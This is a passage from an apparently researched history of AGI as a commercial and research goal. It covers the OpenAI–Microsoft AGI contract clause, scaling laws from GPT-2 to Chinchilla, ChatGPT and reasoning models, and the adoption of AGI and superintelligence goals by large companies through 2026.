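The clause became riskier for Microsoft as the models improved and its investment grew to about $13 billion. The contract let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been achieved, although OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Experts had not agreed on a definition of AGI, but in principle six directors could have voted to declare it and cut Microsoft off from the next generation of models.

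In practice, the board would probably have had trouble enforcing a disputed declaration of AGI against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, since it couldn't enforce its own dismissal of the chief executive. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and calculated that this would cost about $25 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors had left the board.

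### A hundred billion dollars

By then the two companies had reportedly agreed on a more measurable test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

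Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI before Microsoft had earned its return. Under the profit test, OpenAI could end Microsoft's access only after building something capable of paying the investors everything they were due. According to GeekWire, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which Nadella discussed in court, projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. That is close enough to the reported $100 billion to suggest that Microsoft's entitlement made up most of it, though the memo also described a 20% annual increase from 2025.

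OpenAI was left in a weaker position. Its 2025 revenue, before costs, was a little over $20 billion, so it was a long way from AGI under the profit-based definition, however capable its models became. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse".

The test made little sense as a definition of AGI, because it measured earnings rather than ability. A chatbot of moderate ability might have qualified by selling enough advertising, while a machine that cured cancer and gave the treatment away would not. The test wasn't completely precise either, because it depended on what a system could earn rather than what it had earned, so someone would still have had to judge a forecast.

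### A panel, and then a date

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on the change. The 2019 agreement required Microsoft's approval, which gave Microsoft a chance to fix the clause. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms requiring a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI before it affected the revenue that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

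A decision by the panel that AGI had been reached would have ended revenue sharing and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology also lasted only until AGI. But Microsoft would have kept its licence to the models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to them. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

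The panel addressed the problem of OpenAI judging its own case, but neither company said who would sit on it or what test its members would apply. Contracts in other industries can make payments depend on an expert decision, such as a regulator's approval of a small biotechnology firm's drug. That works because the regulator already exists, has published standards, and has ruled on thousands of other drugs.

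The same deal removed the profit caps. All shareholders now own ordinary shares, and OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at 26%, Microsoft at about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors at 47%. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, and it will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Under the 2019 plan, every dollar beyond the investors' caps would have gone to the charity. The foundation can now expect about 26 cents of each dollar of shareholders' gains, before any extra shares, so it would get less than under the old plan if AGI produces unprecedented wealth, but more if OpenAI is only an ordinary success.

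On 27 February, when OpenAI announced new investors including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). Under an amendment to their deal that OpenAI published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), up to a fixed total that The Information put at $38 billion. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

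| Terms | Who decides, and by what test | If AGI arrives, Microsoft | If AGI arrives, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board, using the Charter's wording | Has no rights to the AGI, but apparently keeps earlier technology | Can use or license the AGI without Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | A system must be able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Loses access only once its full return is within reach | Stays tied to Microsoft until then |
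| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | OpenAI declares; an expert panel verifies by an unpublished test | Loses revenue share, exclusivity and research methods; keeps models to 2032 | Stops sharing revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments are concerned | Receives payments to 2030, up to the limit, and keeps models to 2032 | Pays the same as it would without AGI |

Willison takes the words about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause has ended. He is right about the payments, and probably about everything else that mattered. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the licence for research methods, so AGI may still have a small role in the unpublished text.

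### Vagueness or ordinary bargaining

AGI had been a useful goal partly because nobody had to say exactly what it was. Musk could join to stop Google, Sutskever to build the machine, and Microsoft to sell computing power and catch up with a rival, and all of them could sincerely support the same sentence in the Charter. A contract has to settle the questions that such a sentence leaves open, because at some point one party must pay or give something up and will look for a reason not to. OpenAI and Microsoft first left the decision to a board, then set a profit threshold, then turned to a panel. The profit threshold was the only test with a number in it, but it measured profit rather than AGI itself. The companies eventually stopped making the payments depend on AGI at all.

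A more ordinary explanation is that Microsoft and OpenAI wanted less uncertainty about large payments, and would have removed the clause even if there had been an agreed definition of AGI. Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from the relationship by the time of the trial, according to Quartz (2026), and it would naturally prefer a fixed end date to one that depended on a research breakthrough. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, and in April it gained that freedom along with a limit on what it owed. Both companies cited "greater predictability" as a benefit.

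The more mundane explanation fits the last amendment better. Most of the amendment's terms concern ordinary commercial matters, and even with an agreed test for AGI, neither company would have known when the payments would stop. This explanation fits the earlier changes less well, because a panel to verify a declaration of AGI makes sense only if the parties expect to disagree about whether the declaration is true.

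AGI also hasn't disappeared from contracts. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites a report that part of Amazon's new investment in 2026 could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. A stock market listing would not need a panel to verify it.

OpenAI was giving the term AGI less prominence. Altman published a new set of principles that April, and according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focused less on a future AGI and more on the present than the 2018 Charter had. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September, the share of revenue OpenAI owed Microsoft did not depend on whether AGI had arrived.

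## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws turn the goal into an investment plan

In 2017 Ilya Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, but he could not have told an investor what the first $10 million would achieve. Goertzel's backers at Webmind had no such forecast either. By 2022 a laboratory could train a few small language models and extrapolate from the results to forecast how well a model a hundred times as expensive would predict text. These forecasts probably did more for AGI's standing than any argument from Good or Bostrom, because investors no longer needed a view about the Singularity and could fund one measured improvement before deciding whether to fund another.

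### Predicting the next word

The models were transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a mechanism called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. After "the keys to the cabinet", for example, it can link the coming verb to "keys" rather than "cabinet". Earlier language networks had to process text one word at a time, but a transformer handles every position at once during training, which suits graphics chips and lets it process far more text in the same time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This requires no human labelling, so almost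 any text can be used for training.

The remaining error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. OpenAI trained it only to continue text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but it could also attempt summaries, translations and answers to questions. It could translate a little French, although OpenAI had tried to filter out non-English text and left only 10 megabytes of French in the data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits GPT-2 with showing that one language model might do many tasks without further training. But GPT-2 did most of them badly, and answered only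 4% of questions correctly on one test of factual knowledge.

### An exponent of 0.05

A bigger GPT-2 was the obvious next step, but nobody knew how much better it would be. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported the results of training many transformers, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When they divided the computing power sensibly between the size of the network and the amount of training, the loss followed a simple formula:

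L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

C is the amount of computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which reduces the loss by about 11%.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the formula | Equally likely tokens that would give the same loss |
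|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5.4 |

The last column expresses the loss as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. That number falls from about 14 with 1 petaflop/s-day of training to about five with 10,000.

Halving the loss at this rate takes about a million times as much compute (2^20), which looks like a terrible return. The trend was attractive because it was so regular. It held across eight orders of magnitude of compute and showed no sign of bending at the upper end. The design of the network also mattered little. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Better results therefore didn't depend on new ideas about the mind.

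Researchers could test a small transformer by checking whether its loss fit the scaling-law trend. Earlier AGI projects such as OpenCog had no comparable test for a partial system.

### How a curve justifies the next run

Suppose a laboratory has trained models for $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and their losses fall on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. The laboratory can then tell its funders what loss to expect from a $10 million model. If the new model's loss falls on the line, the laboratory has a fourth data point and a better case for spending $100 million. If it doesn't, the engineers can look for a mistake before anyone spends more. Investors can decide after each model whether to fund the next one.

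An investor relying on the curve also has to believe that a lower loss will bring useful abilities, and that customers will pay more for them than the training costs. Someone who wants AGI must also believe that those abilities will eventually cover most of what people can do. Kaplan and colleagues had evidence only about the loss. They warned that its smooth decline could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, and wrote that it was still important to find out whether lower loss meant better performance on real tasks.

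They also had no good theory of why the curve existed. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats such laws as local descriptions of the data, because the slope can differ from one range of experiments to another.

Kaplan and colleagues showed that their own formulas would eventually contradict each other. They calculated that a laboratory with ten times the compute should use only about twice as much data, and their formula for compute predicted that the loss would fall by about 11%. But their formula for data implied that doubling the data could cut the loss by only about 6%. They estimated that the conflict would become unavoidable at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten.

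### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the trend almost immediately. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, using a computer cluster that Microsoft provided after its 2019 investment. By the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute. That was within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to break down, but GPT-3's loss stayed very close to it.

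Shortly before GPT-3, some language researchers argued that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". They cited LAMBADA, a test in which a program must supply the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of a model had recently improved scores on it by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 beat the previous record by 8 points when given no examples of the task and by 18 when given a few.

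GPT-3's use of examples attracted the most attention. Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead put a few examples into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues gave it words with random punctuation or spaces between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. GPT-3 got 8% right from an instruction alone, 45% after one worked example and 67% after many. The examples helped without changing any of its parameters because GPT-3 was still only predicting how the text would continue, and a list of solved puzzles is most likely to continue with another solution.

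GPT-3 could also use invented words once they were defined. When a prompt defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, the model wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other" before going out for ice cream.

GPT-3 looked general in a way that DeepMind's Atari player, which used a separate network for each game, had not. The same model could do arithmetic, answer trivia questions and correct grammar, and a user could give it a new task just by typing. It scored 65% on a set of analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, on which applicants averaged 57%.

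GPT-3's abilities had large gaps. It could almost never put a reversed word back in order, and it struggled to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues didn't know to what extent it was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks it had seen in training. They thought it probably learned to unscramble words and use invented ones from the prompt, but must have learned to translate during training.

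### Abilities the curve did not predict

A model's loss reveals little about particular skills, such as arithmetic. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved only about half of two-digit additions and fewer than 10% of three-digit ones, while the full model solved 100% and 80%. The loss curve does not show where between those two sizes a model learns to add.

Some of this jump may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for a partly correct answer. A model that gets each digit right 45% of the time will get a three-digit answer right about 9% of the time. At 93% per digit, that rises to 80%. Steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden new skill. But even someone who understood this in 2019 couldn't have predicted from the curve that a text predictor would become good at addition. A contributor to *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online debate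 about what GPT-3 showed, made the same complaint about loss in general, saying that even OpenAI staff with faith in scaling could not have predicted at what size a model would become interesting.

Forecasting has improved since then. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law could predict scores on several popular tests directly from the training budget, at a fixed ratio of data to network size. This helps a laboratory that already knows which tests it cares about, but is of little use for predicting abilities nobody has thought to test.

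### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also used the scaling laws to recommend, wrongly, that laboratories use most of any extra compute for a larger network. For ten times the compute, they advised 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Other companies followed this advice, and by 2022 the largest such model, from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters but was trained on fewer tokens than GPT-3.

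Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models and described the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget, doubling the network's size halves the data it can be trained on. The best choice of N and D minimises the sum of the second and third terms.

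Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this balance in three ways, and each estimate indicated that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the budget, the old advice called for a network about 30 times as large and three times as much data, while the new advice called for a tenfold increase in both.

They tested this against DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. It scored 67.5% on a set of exam questions from many subjects, over 7 points higher than Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run because it had a quarter as many parameters.

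The older estimate was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for every model. The training algorithm makes large adjustments at first and small ones at the end, and the small ones improve the final result. Kaplan and colleagues used the loss partway through a long run as the result for a shorter run, before the model had received its final small adjustments. This made short runs look worse than they needed to and distorted the comparison. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

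Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, and 20 became a popular rule. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which the best ratio was lower for better data. The rule also minimises only the cost of training, so a company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer to save money on every answer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the leading models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio for this reason.

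The correction strengthened the investment case overall. A laboratory could get more for the same money, although it would also run short of data sooner.

### Anthropic and ChatGPT

Some of the people who had found the scaling laws soon left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper. Amodei later said the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute and that scale alone would not make them safe. They wanted to study safety on the most capable models, so Anthropic had to pay for training runs as expensive as OpenAI's.

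Anthropic's early funding still resembled DeepMind's more than an ordinary technology company's. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had backed DeepMind, led a $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round the next year. Both were already giving money to reduce risks from AI. Scaling laws had not yet attracted many investors who had no prior interest in the subject. The sums were also small by later standards. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

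OpenAI reached a much wider public when it released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. It was based on a successor to GPT-3, trained further to answer people instead of continuing their text. First, people wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Then they ranked several of its answers to the same question, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the model towards answers that the second network scored highly.

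Compute explains only part of this success. Earlier in 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this extra training to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Brown and colleagues had already written in 2020 that pure prediction would probably hit limits, and suggested reinforcement learning and learning from human judgements as ways past them.

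### What the money buys in 2026

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, now gives compute less of the credit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote in December that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research. McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Our World in Data gives an outside estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

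This is consistent with the 2020 curve, which describes what happens when a laboratory adds compute without changing its methods. A better algorithm lowers the whole curve. One that makes training ten times as efficient reduces loss by the same 11% as buying ten times the hardware.

The two kinds of progress are hard to separate, however. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But they point out that much design work was meant to stop very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that wouldn't show up in small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10% on a small run but makes a large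 one four times as efficient. The larger gain depends on the extra compute as well as the algorithm, so it can't be credited to the algorithm alone.

Loss is still a useful measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed loss as a common yardstick for the leading companies. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But Kaplan notes that the measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, through which models now learn much of their skill at science and programming.

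### Whether language models are a detour

Some people who had long wanted AGI were unimpressed. Peter Voss, who took part in the email discussion that produced the term "AGI", argued with Mladjan Jovanovic in "Why We Don't Have AGI Yet" (2023) that purely statistical approaches were unlikely to achieve it. A language model stops learning after one enormous training run. In his view, an intelligent machine should learn continuously from small amounts of experience, as a person does, and form concepts it can revise.

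The facts behind this objection are undisputed. A person reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 4,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 could use the word "screeg" correctly after one definition, but it did not retain the word after the prompt ended.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, raised a more fundamental objection in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), which defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data, so high skill is not in itself a sign of intelligence. By this standard, laboratories that followed the scaling laws were paying for skill rather than intelligence. In 2024 Chollet said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because it had drawn so much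 attention to language models and had led other laboratories to stop publishing.

Chollet had also made a test, a collection of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a new rule, so memorised answers don't help. People find most of the puzzles easy. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years of larger models raised the score to only about 5%, which supported his view.

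Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it could use 172 times as much computation. o3 was a reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* cautions that brute force can also raise scores when computation grows exponentially, and that the published charts for o1, o3's predecessor, could not rule this out, although OpenAI had probably done better than brute force. Chollet accepted o3 as a real advance, which he attributed to a search through possible lines of reasoning rather than to a larger text predictor.

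He was right that more text prediction alone had not solved his puzzles. Later results suggest that the added training mattered a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index of tests began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. But "detour" implies that researchers would have to turn back, and OpenAI instead kept the language model and trained it further. Without a model that already knew a lot about language and mathematics, reinforcement learning would have had few successes to build on, as happened with the Atari player in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

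Companies can also pay for the added training in stages. Microsoft AI (2026) describes its MAI-Thinking-1 model as combining "a simple scaling approach" to text prediction with reinforcement learning that brings steady gains over thousands of steps, each costing more than the last.

Voss's objection about continuous learning has held up better than the prediction he drew from it. Developers have mostly worked around the problem with longer prompts and stored notes, which let a model use recent input without changing its parameters. Legg defines AGI only by what a machine can do, so his definition allows such workarounds. Voss and Chollet care about how the machine learns, so even if it could do a person's whole job, they might still want to know how much training that had taken.

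## 2023 to 2026: large companies and governments adopt the goal

ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and its subsidiary DeepMind had been working towards AGI since 2010, but a much smaller rival, OpenAI, had made the product that people were trying. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

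In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Demis Hassabis recalled that many people in 2010 had thought general AI was "a farfetched science fiction technology". He now expected AI, "and ultimately AGI", to drive one of the greatest transformations in history. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used a milder phrase, "our most capable and responsible general AI systems", according to The Next Web. DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence. Its merger with Google Brain gave it less, but put people who wanted AGI in charge of the research behind Google's main products.

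Other companies soon named the same goal or a more ambitious one:

| Date | Organisation | Stated goal | Resources announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google DeepMind | AI, "and ultimately AGI" | Google's computers and the staff of both groups |
| July 2023 | xAI | A "good" AGI that tries to understand the universe | 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis by late 2024 |
| July 2023 | DeepSeek | To solve the mystery of AGI | Backing from its founder's hedge fund |
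| August 2023 | Amazon's AGI group | AGI, in the group's name | No separate figure |
| January 2024 | Meta | "General intelligence", available to everyone | 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year |
| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | One product, a safe superintelligence | About $3 billion by April 2025 |
| February 2025 | Alibaba | AGI, and from September superintelligence | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, for cloud computing and AI |
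| June 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | "Personal superintelligence for everyone" | Part of Meta's $64–72 billion capital budget for the year |
| November 2025 | Microsoft's superintelligence team | "Humanist superintelligence" | No separate figure |

These commitments to AGI varied widely in seriousness. At Amazon, AGI was the name of a department with ordinary products to deliver. Its head scientist, Rohit Prasad, had led research on the Alexa voice assistant, and his group later built the Nova models that Amazon sells to cloud customers. DeepSeek was closer to the DeepMind of 2010 in its stated aim. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told interviewers that the goal was AGI. He funded the company with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and gave the models away.

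Meta's announcement was the most surprising. Silicon Republic's *Meta focuses research efforts on ‘general intelligence’ AI* (2024) reported that Mark Zuckerberg's new long-term vision was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". Jerome Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI work until mid-2022, used to dismiss AGI as "technobabble", according to DailyAI's *Zuckerberg says Meta is joining the race to build AGI* (2024). Yann LeCun, still the company's chief AI scientist, rejected the term altogether. Zuckerberg admitted he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025) cites this remark as evidence that the term is a vague label for promised abundance.

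In the same interview, with The Verge, Zuckerberg presented the goal as a way to attract researchers, explaining that many of the best want to work on the most ambitious problems. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) also treated the announcement, which came with a merger of Meta's two advanced AI divisions, as a recruiting move. By 2024 Meta, a company worth about a trillion dollars, was advertising its interest in AGI to attract researchers, whereas researchers at Goertzel's 2006 workshop had confided that they hid theirs to protect their reputations.

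Pay for those researchers had also risen. OpenAI's first researchers had joined for $275,000 a year. When Meta founded its superintelligence lab in June 2025, Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers hired from rivals, and Sam Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Altman's figure needs some caution because OpenAI was losing staff to Meta. But Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI as part of a deal to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

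### What the money is for

Musser overstates AGI's influence in writing that it has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have made a little more than $2 trillion in capital expenditures over their entire histories, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), but that total includes Amazon's warehouses, as well as data centres built many years before ChatGPT.

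Spending has nonetheless grown quickly. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Meta alone plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion, about five times what it spent in 2023.

Very little of this money is meant for AGI in the way Thiel's investment in DeepMind was. The clearest recent example of such funding is the investment in Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. The company promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so its investors had no other reason to invest. The first $3 billion it raised equals about a day and a half of the four large companies' capital spending.

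OpenAI's funding is harder to classify. In March 2025 the company announced a $40 billion investment, led by SoftBank, under the title "New funding to build towards AGI". It also cited ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in the announcement, so an investor could have wanted a share of that business regardless of the AGI goal.

There is some direct evidence about the large companies' motives. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that Meta's investors wanted better products that would sell more advertising, and saw superintelligence as at most a means to that end. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. That demand is for existing models, and it could justify many new data centres even if AGI never came.

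Meta's chip purchases show how the two purposes mix. Meta (2024) described two clusters of the kind it used to train its Llama 3 language models, each with about 24,000 graphics chips. Together they held about a seventh of the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Nobody can divide the spending exactly between the two purposes, because a company can train a larger model next year on chips that answer users' questions today. Fried reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run so far. A laboratory funded only by people who believed in AGI could not have paid for a training run of that size.

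### "Powerful AI" and superintelligence

As more companies adopted the goal, several of their leaders stopped using its name. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that "AGI" was imprecise and had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote employee does, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each faster than a person. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

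Amodei's goal is more demanding than Legg's AGI. A machine that matched typical people at every desk job would meet Legg's definition but fall far short of Amodei's. Amodei's goal also requires many copies, because a single brilliant machine could not do the work of a country.

In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Meta and Microsoft adopted the term within the year. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, called the term "better marketing than science" for now.

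Their scepticism applies well to Meta. In his memo, Zuckerberg promised to make superintelligence personal and available to everyone, but the plans he listed were new versions of Llama, an assistant with a billion monthly users, and smart glasses. Llama 4 had recently disappointed, and Meta had no reasoning model to offer. This fits the argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that vague technological promises survive setbacks better than specific ones because their promoters can rebrand them. A claim that a drug works can be tested and rejected, but a company can change its goal from "general intelligence" to "superintelligence" in eighteen months and keep many of the same people and products.

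Microsoft's case is odder. Its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI itself and had capped how much computation it could use to train a model. Freed from this in October 2025, it set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, who had joined in 2024. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and proposed systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. His main example was a diagnostic system that solved 85% of difficult published medical cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. (The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books.)

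By the definitions most researchers use, such a system is superhuman narrow AI rather than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Suleyman preferred the narrow kind, arguing that it would be easier to contain. He told Albergotti (2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*) that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

Microsoft's next steps seemed less restrained. By June 2026 it had seven new models, and Suleyman wanted it to rank with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as one of the top four laboratories, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Insists He’s Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*. Although he had rejected the race, he now gave a commercial reason for being in it, arguing that a company of Microsoft's size could not depend on someone else for the most valuable technology of all time.

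### The automated researcher

OpenAI also set narrower, dated targets. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The intern would carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The later system would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

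On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target by its own measurements. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour by mid-August. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran and counted eight hours as a workday, so one agent running 24 hours a day for each researcher would give a ratio of three. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took the figure to mean three days of research output for each human day, but the figure does not measure output.

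More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' work, and people still decided what to study. Planning is what would distinguish OpenAI's target for 2028, an AI researcher, from its target for 2026, an AI intern, so meeting the 2026 target is weak evidence that the company will meet the 2028 one.

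An automated researcher is different from AGI, because it could design excellent machine-learning experiments and still be bad at planning a wedding or negotiating a lease. It could also arrive later than AGI, since a machine that matched ordinary people at most tasks might still be a poor scientist. OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly for the reason I. J. Good gave, that it could help build its own successors. The company calls this recursive self-improvement and concedes that it does not yet know how to carry the process through to the end safely.

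These companies' terms describe different goals. "Powerful AI" sets a higher bar than AGI, "superintelligence" can mean anything from Bostrom's machine to a diagnostic program, and the automated researcher is a route to the others. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all use the same method. They train large language models on text and then improve them with reinforcement learning, so a company could change its stated goal without changing much in its data centres. Greg Brockman seemed to accept this when a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and reads it as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

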